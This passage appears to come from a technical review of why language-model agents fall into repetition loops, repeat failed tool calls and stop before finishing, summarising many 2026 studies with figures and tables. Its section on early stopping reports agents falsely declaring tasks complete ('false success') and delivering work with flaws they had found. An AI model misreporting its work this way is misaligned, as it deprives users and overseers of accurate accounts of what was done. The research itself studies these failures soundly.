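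Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a second kind of walk. At the root, the example walks chose one of five arms at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the root if it was the wrong one. A model that learned this perfectly would give each arm a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were close to this but slightly uneven, and the same arms tended to be more likely each time it returned to the root. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely arm, even if the difference is tiny. In an average walk, the model visited its most frequent arm 12 times, and it reached the goal in only 44 percent of cases.

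The model's uneven preferences among arms are partly learned, and don't come only from reading its own earlier choices. Across consecutive visits to the root, the most probable arm stayed the same 80 percent of the time. The second most probable arm also stayed the same 60 percent of the time, even though greedy decoding never chose it, so the model can't have been repeating an earlier choice of that arm.

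### Why a loop is hard to leave

Once a loop has begun, each repetition makes the next one more probable. In the two OpenThinker3-1.5B responses above, the probability of the most likely next token rose toward 1 after the final loop started. Pipis and colleagues produced the same effect in the star graph by making 1 in 1,000 training examples an endless loop between start and root. As a loop continued, the trained model's probability of jumping back rose from about 0.3 toward 1. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. A small amount of repetitive text in the training data may therefore be enough to cause this effect in real models.

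Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured the effect in eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They filled each model's context with up to 200 copies of a sentence or other short passage and calculated the probability that the model would continue the pattern. If Qⱼ is the probability of completing another copy after *j* copies, the probability that a loop lasts for *m* more copies after the first *k* is

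Qₖ × Qₖ₊₁ × … × Qₖ₊ₘ₋₁.

If each Q is 0.999, for example, the loop has a 90 percent chance of lasting another 100 copies.

Top-p, a common sampling rule, can make it impossible for a model to leave a loop. It keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. If the next token of the loop has a probability of at least 0.9 on its own, the rule discards every alternative. The model can no longer leave the loop once this happens at every token of the repeated passage. For half of the sentences, that took between 5 and 71 repetitions, depending on the model.

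Removing the top-p rule doesn't solve the problem, however. In 360 attempts at structured output such as tables and lists, Qwen3-4B looped to the length limit 59 times with its recommended settings and 53 times at the same temperature with no tokens discarded. Keeping every token gives the model a chance to leave the loop at each step, but that chance is too small to make much difference before the response runs out of tokens.

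Repetition may sustain itself through attention, the part of a Transformer that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. *Circular Reasoning* found that models attend mainly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Once the recent text consists of repetitions, those repetitions receive even more attention, which makes another one more probable. The same study found that words such as "But" and "Wait" appear unusually often just before a model starts repeating sentences, typically after it has reached an impasse.

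Two interventions support this account to different degrees. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed the repeated passage from the model's stored record of earlier tokens as soon as a loop was detected. This lowered the loop rate by more than 90 percentage points on prompts designed to cause loops. The result shows that the repeated text sustains the loop, but it would fit any account in which models copy their recent text. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the model's attention and left the text in place. Loop rates fell by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, in tests that included inputs designed to provoke excessive reasoning. Attention probably contributes to looping, but this smaller effect suggests that correcting it isn't enough.

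Even a capable model can continue a loop that another model started. When QwQ-32B picked up the student's response about numbers divisible by 22 from an early point, it spotted the student's mistake and solved the problem every time. When it picked up the response later, after the student had been repeating itself for a while, all five of its greedy continuations looped too. An agent may face a similar difficulty when its transcript fills with repeated tool calls.

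### What a higher temperature fixes

The worked example also shows how temperature affects loops. If the probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.30 for the easy step and 0.14 for each of the five candidates, other temperatures change them as follows:

| Temperature | Easy, repeating step | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

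At temperature 1 the student repeats itself only 30 percent of the time, so a long loop is unlikely unless repetition has already become self-reinforcing. But the student still takes the right step with probability 0.14, compared with 0.7 for its teacher. If every wrong step leads back to the same point, the student needs about seven attempts on average and the teacher needs 1.4. No temperature can raise the student's probability of taking the right step above one in six, the value when all six steps are equally likely.

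The star graph also shows that sampling works well against small errors but leaves large ones in place. In a version whose training walks sometimes explored wrong arms, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for an ideal student, and it solved 72 percent of the graphs. When the errors were only slight preferences among equally good arms, every positive temperature the researchers tried raised accuracy from 44 to about 99 percent, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as the teacher's.

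The OpenThinker3 students fit the case of large errors. At high temperatures they rarely loop, but their responses are still much longer than QwQ-32B's. Developers generally recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

The recommended temperature range doesn't always prevent loops. *Circular Reasoning* tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on puzzles and long calculations chosen because they tend to cause loops. The model got stuck repeating sentences 61 percent of the time at temperature 0.1, 45 percent at 0.6 and 4 percent at 1.0. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured how many failed attempts at competition problems kept returning to a line of reasoning already rejected. For a distilled 1.5B model, the share fell from 83 percent with greedy decoding to 48 percent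 with top-p sampling, and for a 7B model it fell from 52 to 38 percent.

Software can also penalise repetition directly, but this can reduce accuracy in mathematics, where derivations need to reuse the same expressions. Chen and Wang found that DRY, a popular penalty, reduced loops but lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points.

### Causes other than learning errors

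*Circular Reasoning* found no significant correlation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Much of the conflict disappears if we separate repeated sentences from repeated digits. At temperature 0.6, larger models got stuck repeating sentences less often. The rate fell from 10 to 5 to 4 percent of responses in Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and from 45 to 37 to 36 percent in distilled Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Repeated digits, however, became more common in the larger Qwen3 models, rising from 19 to 26 percent.

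The digit counts are also less trustworthy. In one of the study's examples, the task is to give 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001. That root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point, and the study's rule could count it as a loop.

Repetition can also come from imprecise arithmetic, which has nothing to do with learning. Some recent models keep a running numerical summary of the text so far and update it with every token. Weng, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Lost in Rounding*, gave Qwen3.5-9B 590 mathematics problems with its recommended sampling settings and changed only the number of bits used to store this summary. The number of responses that ended in exact loops rose from 72 with 32 bits to 113 with 16 bits, because the rounding errors accumulated instead of cancelling out. It fell back to 73 when the researchers kept 16 bits but made the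 direction of rounding random.

Qwen3.5-9B had the same training in every run, so learning errors can't explain why rounding increased its loops. They could still explain the 72 loops that remained at full precision, about 12 percent of this small 2026 model's responses at a recommended temperature. Exact loops were rare in the other five models, so the effect of rounding on loops may be specific to Qwen3.5-9B.

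Compression is another possible cause. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reduced the numbers that make up a model to 2 bits each and found more loops, both before and after the model had reached an answer. The loops after an answer resemble those of the Phi-4 models, which also looped after solving the problem. People often compress models to fit them on consumer devices, though usually less severely, so some of the looping they see may come from the compression rather than the model's size.

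### Could a vague task have the same effect?

The problems in these loop studies were fully specified, so any link to vague tasks is an inference. A vague task may act like a larger *n*. Suppose an agent with complete instructions takes the one sensible next step with probability 0.7 and rereads the instructions with probability 0.3. If a missing detail makes three next steps look equally good, each has a probability of 0.7/3, or about 0.23. Rereading, still at 0.3, is now the most probable step, so a greedy agent, which always takes the most probable step, rereads the instructions.

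The analogy is imperfect because, in the original argument, one step is right and the student fails to recognise it. In a vague task, several steps may be equally reasonable, so even a perfect student would divide its probability among them, and a large model could loop too. But any of those steps would get the agent moving, so a modest temperature should end the loop. The easy step also need not be a repetition. If the training data often included examples of the model asking a question at such points, by the same arithmetic it would be more likely to ask.

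The closest evidence is only suggestive. Fan and colleagues describe reasoning models as "trapped in a self-doubt loop" when a premise is missing, but they measured response length and paragraph similarity, not verbatim loops. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) scrambled the text of mathematics problems and told models how to unscramble it. On one type of scrambling, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and solved none of the problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* calls this looping, but its evidence is also mainly response length. Unlike problems with a missing premise, the scrambled problems still contained all the information needed to solve them.

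The direct test proposed earlier could check this idea by deleting enough details to leave two, three or five possible readings of a task, and running the model at several temperatures. If a vague task acts like a larger *n*, loops under greedy decoding should become more common as the number of readings grows. If the responses only get longer, the explanation is wrong.

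## Why small agents repeat tool calls that failed

Gumaan found that in six small models, the record of a failed tool call in the transcript made the model more likely to repeat that call, although developers expect the error message to discourage it. The models covered a narrow range of sizes, from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. All the tasks were fully specified, so the study didn't test vague tasks.

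### What a recorded failure does to the next call

The main test used a simulated office with twelve tools for jobs such as finding contacts, writing files and sending messages. Gumaan stopped each task just before a chosen step, took the correct call for that step and broke it in one of eight ways. For example, `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')` became `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, which fails because the tool has no `contact_name` argument. Gumaan used the same pool of mistakes for every model. If the models had made their own, the larger ones' mistakes would have been rarer and harder, making a comparison by size unfair.

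The study measures how probable the broken call is before and after the harness records its failure. If C is again the text that the model reads, *a* the failed call and *o* its error message, the corrective gain is

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C ⊕ (a, o)).

The gain is positive if recording the failure made the call less likely, as developers intend, and negative if it made the call more likely. It is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.72. For example, if a call's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the gain is ln 0.01 − ln 0.05 = −1.61 nats.

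The average gain was negative for all six models, and in each model it was negative on at least 90 percent of the test items. It averaged −1.03 nats per token, making each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as likely. These factors multiply, so a whole call, at −17.4 nats, became roughly 35 million times as likely. An increase that large is possible only because most of the failed calls were extremely improbable to begin with, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent would repeat one.

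Two other measures are closer to an agent's behavior. One compares the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong calls. The failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after the failure. The other measure is whether greedy decoding reproduces the failed call token for token. This happened on no items before the failure and on 19 percent of items afterwards.

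| Model | Parameters | Gain per token (nats) | Failed call's share, before | Failed call's share, after | Exact greedy repeats, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 billion | −1.21 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36 billion | −0.93 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 billion | −0.94 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 billion | −1.47 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | −0.92 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
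| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 billion | −0.71 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

Nearly all the exact repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B had the most negative gain per token, yet it never exactly repeated a failed call under greedy decoding. A negative gain makes repetition more likely, but not always by enough to change what the model writes.

Gumaan also tested the three smallest models on repairing short Python functions, and the gain was again about −1 nat per token. The error messages in this test came from the Python interpreter, so Gumaan's wording for the office tools can't explain the effect.

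### Copying and meaning

A failure record puts the text of the call into the transcript, and it also marks the call as a failure. To separate the two effects, Gumaan wrote three versions of the tool's reply to the same call: an error message, a report of success, and a neutral acknowledgement that doesn't reveal how the call went. With the neutral reply, any change in the call's probability must come from its presence in the transcript:

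copying = log P(a | C ⊕ (a, neutral)) − log P(a | C).

Replacing the neutral reply with the error message then isolates the effect of the message:

meaning = log P(a | C ⊕ (a, error)) − log P(a | C ⊕ (a, neutral)).

The two add up to −G. On the office tasks, copying accounted for 14.5 of the 17.4 nats, or 83 percent. The error message added the rest, pushing slightly toward repetition, perhaps because it mentions the tool and the argument again. In program repair, the error message pushed slightly away from the failed program, but copying had a much larger effect in the other direction. The neutral reply might read as mild approval, but using the success report as the baseline instead gave much the same result.

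Experiments that changed the transcript support this explanation. Neither a longer error message that named the correct argument nor a shorter one measurably changed the probability of a repeat. Quoting the failed call inside the error message raised the log-probability of a repeat by 0.7 nats. Recording the same failure twice raised it by 3.3 nats, much as each repetition of a sentence makes the next one more probable in a text loop. When the transcript recorded a different wrong call instead, the log-probability of the original call was 13.7 nats lower than with the normal transcript. Most of the effect therefore depends on the exact text of the call rather than on the presence of a failure.

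Copying also makes the correct call more likely, because the two calls share most of their text. But the correct call's log-probability rose by only 4.3 nats, less than the failed call's.

### The model's own mistakes

In these tests the researcher chose the mistakes, but in a real run the model writes the failed call itself, usually because it gave that call a fairly high probability. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, Gumaan (2026) examined this difference by having eight models in the same size range play Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

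When the researcher chose the bad moves, the result resembled the earlier one, with an average gain of −1.38 nats per token, but it varied more between models. Four models clearly became more likely to repeat the move, while Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to. When the bad moves were ones the model itself rated highly, recording the failure helped, with an average gain of +1.34 nats per token.

The two results are consistent because, once a move is in the transcript, its probability depends only weakly on how probable it was before. Greedy decoding never chose moves with an initial probability below 1 percent, but it chose them 22 percent of the time after the failure was recorded. For moves with an initial probability above 30 percent, the rate fell from 91 to 38 percent. Recording a failure therefore causes the model to repeat some moves it would not have chosen otherwise, and only partly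 suppresses the mistakes it was already likely to make.

An agent that keeps repeating its own call is usually in the second situation. The record probably makes another repeat less likely, but not by enough to prevent many of them. Gumaan didn't run this comparison on tool calls, but if the same holds for them, the rise from 0.06 to 0.54 overstates how much the record contributes to real loops.

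### Four remedies

To see what happens when a model makes its own mistakes, Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. The study compared the standard transcript with four remedies:

- **Description.** The harness replaces the failed call with a short note on what went wrong, such as an unrecognised argument name, and doesn't quote the call.
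- **Ban.** The decoder makes it impossible to write a failed call again. It blocks only the last token of the banned text, because the correct call often begins the same way.
- **Instruction.** The system prompt tells the model not to repeat a call that has failed.
- **Deletion.** The harness removes the failed attempt and its error message from the transcript.

In the table, a run ended in a loop if the agent used all its steps and had repeated an action.

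| Harness | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transcript | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Instruction | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Ban | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Description and ban | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Deletion | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Of the single remedies, only the ban and deletion clearly changed the repeat rate. The experiment had only 24 tasks, so the drops under the description and the instruction could be chance. In the separate probability test, the instruction had almost no effect on repetition. Yet the agent solved 14 tasks with the instruction and 10 without it. Gumaan doesn't know why, but suggests that the instruction may make the model more careful in general.

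The description did better in the probability test, removing 76 percent of the negative gain, but the researcher chose the mistakes in that test. When two small models played the three games freely, they repeated 72 percent of their failed moves with the standard transcript, 71 percent with the instruction, 75 percent with the description, 94 percent with deletion and 3 percent with the ban. The description prevents copying, but Gumaan found that it also preserves most of the model's original preference for the move. A model can therefore repeat a mistake it strongly favors as often as before. Only the ban substantially reduced exact repeats in both settings.

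### Why deletion produced the most repetition

Deleting a failed attempt restores the text the model read just before it made the mistake. An agent using greedy decoding therefore writes the same call and fails again, the harness deletes the attempt again, and the cycle continues until the steps run out. Sampling would break the cycle by varying the next call, so Gumaan limits the conclusion to greedy decoding and expects a weaker effect at low temperatures.

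The opposite advice comes from Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, who recommends clearing the context before every retry. Yang's mathematical model assumes that the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and that each later attempt, made with a failure in the context, succeeds with a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is then

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹.

The main evidence comes from Verdent's coding agent, which solved 76.1 percent of its tasks in one attempt and 81.2 percent within three. If every attempt had independently had the same chance of success, the agent would have solved 98.6 percent within three. Yang attributes the shortfall to failed attempts left in the context, and finds that an 11.3 percent chance of success on each retry reproduces the 81.2 percent.

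Yang calculated p₁ from the 81.2 percent, so that fit is not a test. A simpler explanation is that the tasks left after a first attempt are the harder ones. Another agent in the same paper began every attempt with a fresh context and still solved only 49.5 percent of its tasks within five attempts, whereas independent attempts would be expected to solve 86.7 percent. Yang attributes that gap to task difficulty, which could also explain Verdent's figures. Deletion may still help an agent that samples its calls, but these figures don't show that it does.

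### Why less repetition did not bring more success

With the ban, the agent solved 10 of the 24 tasks, the same number as without it. Avoiding a failed call only helps if the model can find a better one, and Qwen2.5-0.5B often couldn't. In 18 percent of its actions, it didn't write a call. For example, it would write that it had cancelled a meeting without calling the tool to do so. Changing how the harness records failures doesn't address this.

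In one task, the agent had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result in a file. Without the remedies, it converted the distance correctly, then tried to save the number with the call `write_file(path='reports/conversion.md', content=str(54.6806))`. The harness rejected the call, and the agent wrote it four more times before the run ended. Under the ban, it added pieces of the error message to the same call as an extra argument. Under the description, the failed call was no longer in the transcript, but the agent still wrote it five times. It evidently got the call from the task itself, so copying can't be the only cause of repetition.

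The example also shows that the repeat rates can be too low, because a call with a useless extra argument counts as new. This is true even in the study's second count, which ignores the order of a call's arguments and gave the same percentages. Under the ban, the agent was still effectively in an action loop, but the 8 percent figure does not reflect this.

Similarly, in the games, the ban nearly eliminated exact repeats, but the share of illegal moves fell only from 81 to 79 percent because the models replaced one illegal move with another.

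### How a missing detail could start a loop

None of the tasks in these studies left out necessary information, so any link between vague tasks and repeated calls is an inference. The sales request from the first section says to send the file "to the team" but gives no address. If the agent guesses one, such as team@company.example, and the email program rejects it, the wrong guess is then in the transcript, where the model can copy it.

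The closest evidence comes from one of the eight kinds of broken call, in which Gumaan replaced a real contact's name with a name that wasn't in the address book. The gain for this error averaged between −19 and −34 nats in the four models with data, among the strongest effects of any error type. However, the request in those tasks contained the correct name. An invented name is also improbable at first, so its probability can rise further.

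Vagueness could make copying worse in a second way. A complete request makes one address very probable, but a vague one may spread the probability over many guesses, so whichever guess the agent writes would have started with a fairly low probability. In the games, improbable moves were the ones that became more likely after a recorded failure. This argument is speculative because it assumes that vague tasks spread probability this way and that tool calls behave like game moves.

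Two things limit how often this could happen. First, many wrong guesses don't fail. If the sales agent emails the file to finance, the call succeeds, so there is no failed call to copy. Second, the agent can often look up the missing detail, here by opening the address book.

A ban would be risky here because an agent that can't retry the rejected address might guess another one and reach the wrong people. Gumaan similarly warns that an agent that keeps trying new calls can do more damage than one that is stuck.

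### Whether larger models do the same

Larger models in the study generally had a less negative gain. Among the SmolLM2 models, the gain was −23.9 nats per call at 135 million parameters, −18.6 at 360 million and −13.9 at 1.7 billion. The improvement came from weaker copying, and the larger models responded no better to the error message.

A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan reports this figure to argue against using it. Leaving out one model at a time moves the crossing point to between 20 and 79 billion, and even 20 billion is more than ten times the size of the largest model tested. Model families also differ. Qwen2.5-0.5B had the same gain per call as SmolLM2-1.7B, which is more than three times as large. Only SmolLM2 was tested at more than one size, so the trend within families is based on three models. At larger sizes, copying might keep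 weakening or the error message might begin to outweigh it, and the data can't show which.

Training, as well as size, affects how strongly a model tends to copy. In the games study, Gumaan followed the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 through its stages of training. The model already had a negative gain, −0.52 nats per token, before it was trained to follow instructions. This suggests that the tendency to copy comes from the initial training on large amounts of text. After later training on pairs of better and worse responses, the gain was −0.12, too close to zero to distinguish from no effect.

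Some much larger models repeat calls too. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions they had to answer by searching documents or databases. It measured the share of questions on which a model made the same call with the same arguments more than once. On one set of multi-part questions, the share was 45.5 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 39.5 percent for GPT-5-mini. For Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, it was at most 2.2 percent on each of the five sets. These figures include questions with a single repeat, so they don't show how often models got stuck in long loops. The models also wrote their calls in a format designed for the experiment instead of using their makers' own tool interfaces, which may have affected some models more than others.

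These rates come from agents that chose one call at a time. When Otani and colleagues had the models plan all their calls in advance and revise the plan only after a failure, Gemini 3 Flash's rate on the multi-part questions fell from 45.5 to 5.9 percent. On one set of database questions it fell from 29.3 to 1.9 percent, and accuracy rose from 69 to 85 percent. In the trials with Qwen2.5-0.5B, fewer repeats did not come with more success. A capable model may make better use of the steps it saves, though planning ahead may also have helped in other ways.

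### Loops in the harness's own code

In all the cases so far, the model itself repeated the call. *When Agents Do Not Stop* instead scanned agent projects only for loops that the surrounding code causes. It ran no agents, so it provides no evidence about the effects of vague tasks or model size.

The scanner flagged 74 possible cases, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. Those projects make up 0.7 percent of the 6,549 scanned, which is a minimum because the scanner misses some cases. A check against two other methods found seven more cases. The most common patterns were retries after an error (17 cases), repeated rounds of tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14).

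In one case, the code of a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA added the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the transcript and queried the model again whenever it returned neither a tool call nor usable text. The code had no limit on these retries, and each one made the transcript longer. A weaker model might return empty replies more often than a stronger one and so trigger this loop more often. Someone watching the weaker model could easily blame it for a fault in the code.

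Many of these loops have an exit that depends on the model, for example on whether it stops requesting tools. A numerical limit can also apply to the wrong loop. If one agent repeatedly starts another, a limit on the second agent's turns ends each of its runs but doesn't stop the first agent from starting it again. *When Agents Do Not Stop* recommends limits on steps, retries, time and transcript size.

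### What step limits and repeat detectors can do

A step limit on the whole run will end any loop, but only after the agent has used up its steps, and it doesn't help the agent finish the task. In the file-saving example, the six-step limit stopped the agent after five identical failures.

OpenDev, the coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, checks for repeated tool calls. It converts each call's tool name and arguments into a short code and compares it with the codes of the 20 most recent calls. Its developers added this check after watching agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. It catches such loops within three repetitions, much sooner than the limits they had used before. Like any exact-match rule, it would miss an agent that adds a new piece of error message to its call each time.

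When a harness detects a loop, it commonly adds a reminder to the transcript. In *RADAgent*, two loops continued after this reminder and ended only when the agent reached its call limit. Most of that system's loops involved an agent that had already finished its work, and a reminder may be less effective when the agent doesn't know how to proceed.

*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) reports the largest test of reminders. The researchers gave 90 bug-fixing tasks to three models, the smallest with 27 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to small models. Their detector raised 164 alerts about exact repetition. The agent switched to a different action immediately after 80 of them, but in 60 of those 80 cases it began repeating itself again later in the task. Agents responded better to alerts about a series of errors with no attempt at recovery. After 100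 of the 110 such alerts that a judge model considered valid, the agent made a real change within the next three steps. The researchers didn't run the detector without reminders, so the study can't show how many agents would have changed their actions anyway.

Yang and colleagues compared four kinds of help. A brief reminder worked best overall, and advice written by a second model for the specific situation did no better than a fixed suggestion. None of the four much changed how often the agents fixed the bug, which was in 101 of 270 runs without help and 99 to 105 with it. Exact repetition occurred in only 34 of the 1,080 runs with help, so even preventing it entirely could have changed few outcomes.

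## Why agents stop before the task is done

Some agents stop early instead of looping. An agent may declare the task finished when it isn't, treat a recoverable error as final, hand back control at the end of a stage, or quit when information is missing without asking for it. Researchers have often measured false claims of completion, but rarely silent quitting over missing information. Most of the evidence comes from large models on tasks with complete instructions, so it shows how agents stop early but not whether vague tasks or small models make this more common.

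### How often agents end their own runs

*DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can get published research software running, with 51 runs per model. It separately counts the runs that the agent ended and the runs that hit a time or step limit.

| Model | Ended by the agent | Of these, failed | Cut off by a limit | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 5 | 26 | 22 |
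| GPT-5.4-Mini | 45 | 42 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 | 15 | 23 | 22 |
| Grok 4.20 | 32 | 28 | 19 | 17 |

Across the five models, agents ended 102 of the 181 failed runs themselves. GPT-5.4-Mini stopped on its own in 42 of its 47 failures, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 5 of 27 and ran out of time or steps in the other 22. A longer time limit might help DeepSeek-V4-Pro but would do little for GPT-5.4-Mini.

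These counts don't show whether the agent claimed success or reported failure, or whether it could have finished by continuing. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for small models. GPT-5.4-Mini is not a substitute because it runs on OpenAI's servers.

### Declaring the task finished

This kind of early stop looks like success in a transcript because the agent writes a confident closing message, as the sales agent did when it reported a clean file and never sent the email. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this "false success". On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, it accounted for 75.8 percent of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. The agents typically read data in the apps, changed nothing, and claimed the job was done. False success was more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little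 exploration.

The share of failed attempts that agents falsely report as successes varies with the setting. In robot-manipulation tasks, *CodeActionBench* (2026) found that it ranged from 15 to 34 percent, depending on the agent. A budget limit can also end an attempt before the agent reports anything, which leaves its final judgement unknown.

Agents often make these false claims when they have made no measurable progress. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested ten models that controlled an agent in a simulated physical environment. Depending on the model, in 65 to 88 percent of false success reports the agent had moved no closer to its target and changed no relevant object. When the agents did reach the goal and report it correctly, they did so within about two steps.

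Submitting work may itself prompt agents to stop. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) studied long tasks in which agents can submit work for grading several times. On the AutoLab benchmark, agents ended 65.6 percent of runs themselves, after using a median of 32 percent of their budget. A recent submission predicted that an agent was about to stop, but a lack of recent improvement did not. The last submission before a stop was a new best 26 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for other submissions in the same runs.

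An agent may submit because it is already wrapping up, so the order of events doesn't prove that submitting causes it to stop. *Compiled Agency* (2026), which had coding agents write programs that play games, supports this explanation. Nine of its models mentioned finalising the work more often before their last evaluation than before earlier ones. In seven of those nine, the last evaluation re-tested an unchanged program.

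*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested the decision to stop more directly by starting agents from points where the work was incomplete but could still be completed. Under a comparison controller, 40 of 66 runs ended too early, but none did when the harness accepted a stop only with evidence that the task was done. Most of these early stops were therefore avoidable, though avoiding them did not always lead to success. On three kinds of fault held back for testing, requiring this evidence cut early stops from 6 of 18 runs to none, while completed tasks rose only from 30 to 31 of 36.

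An agent may also find a severe flaw while reviewing its own work and deliver the work without fixing it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on 100 scientific research tasks, and this happened in 82.5 percent of the 800 runs. In one GLM-5.2 run, the agent never wrote the review, and the results file still contained the words "To be filled in Stage F". Better checking alone would not stop agents from leaving flaws they have already found, although small models may also be worse at checking.

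### Treating a recoverable error as final

Here the transcript shows a failed call or an empty result, perhaps one more attempt, and then a message that the task can't be done. That message may be justified. *When Tools Fail* (2026), for example, tells its agents to halt and report the reason if no available tool can do a required step. A researcher has to know that the agent had another way to proceed before calling the stop premature.

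*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) contains 830 test questions that agents answer by calling functions from a library of 4,450. Every question has at least two solutions that share no functions, so the harness can disable a function the agent calls and still leave another solution available. For instance, if function A stops working, the agent may have to combine functions B and C.

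All the models lost accuracy when this happened, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models scored higher overall, but their size gave only weak protection against such errors. Agents struggled partly because they had to find the alternative. Even when the prompt listed all the functions they needed, recovery became harder as the researchers added irrelevant ones. In a separate comparison, adding details to make the question less ambiguous significantly helped some models.

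These results don't show how often agents quit, because giving up, answering wrongly and retrying a dead function all count as the same failure in the accuracy score. When the researchers disabled every solution, some models recognised that none was available, while others kept going until they ran out of turns. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

Newer models often persist for too long instead. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) inserted faults into 102 software-repair tasks and gave agents 80 steps. Some faults cleared if the agent tried again, so stopping before a retry counted as premature. Others, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change, needed outside help. On the faults that needed help, eight frontier models gathered enough evidence to recognise the problem in 98.6 percent of runs, yet about a third of runs used all 80 steps.

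The researchers then gave agents a tool for passing the problem to a human. The share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent, with only a few premature handoffs. The tool had almost no effect on Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found a similar problem in search tasks, where agents kept searching after judging their results useless. The models it tested included a small one, Qwen2.5-7B. An agent that encounters an error may therefore be more likely to persist than to quit, though neither study compared vague tasks with clear ones.

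### Handing back control at the end of a stage

In a chat, a model completes part of the work, reports on it and waits for the user. The same behavior leaves the task unfinished in a harness that ends the run at the first reply without a tool call, and the transcript ends with a progress report and an offer to continue.

Fei and colleagues asked their agents to work through planning, literature search, experiments, analysis, writing and review, in six stages. They told the agents not to compute one number and stop, and to produce a results file before the end of the run. But one run with Qwen3.7-Max ended after four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent had written a hypothesis and an alternative it had rejected, and had described what would prove the hypothesis wrong. In its last message, it said that it was stopping and that the first stage was complete, and ended with "Ready for your next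 instruction." It had written no code and produced no results file.

Two other runs ended while work was in progress. Another Qwen3.7-Max agent started some forecasting models in the background, promised to check the results, and asked the user what to focus on next. No user was there to answer, and the harness shut down the unfinished job. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent measured how fast its model would train, started the training, and ended its turn expecting a scheduled wake-up. The session closed before the wake-up came, so the agent submitted no predictions. The harness recorded the run as a "success" because the software had exited normally.

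In all three runs, the agent acted as if someone or something would restart it. Habits learned from chat are a plausible cause, but the study didn't test this. One test would be to tell some agents that nobody will reply.

A judge model that read the complete records found premature termination in 129 of the 800 runs, or 16.1 percent. It found weaker signs in another 108. The clear cases varied widely by model, with 100 runs each:

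| Model | Harness | Premature terminations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Codex | 44 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Code | 23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 13 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Claude Code | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 6 |

GPT-5 mini was the only model in the Codex harness, so its high count could come from either the model or the harness. But counts for the six models that shared the Claude Code harness ranged from 6 to 23, so the model does affect the count.

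The 16.1 percent covers premature termination, which the study defines as giving up at the first sign of difficulty. This also includes agents that treat an error as final, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents stop at the end of a stage. It also excludes the two runs with unfinished background jobs, which the study classified as a failure to interact with the environment and a failure to deliver. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts overall, but Fei and colleagues consider this group of labels less reliable than most.

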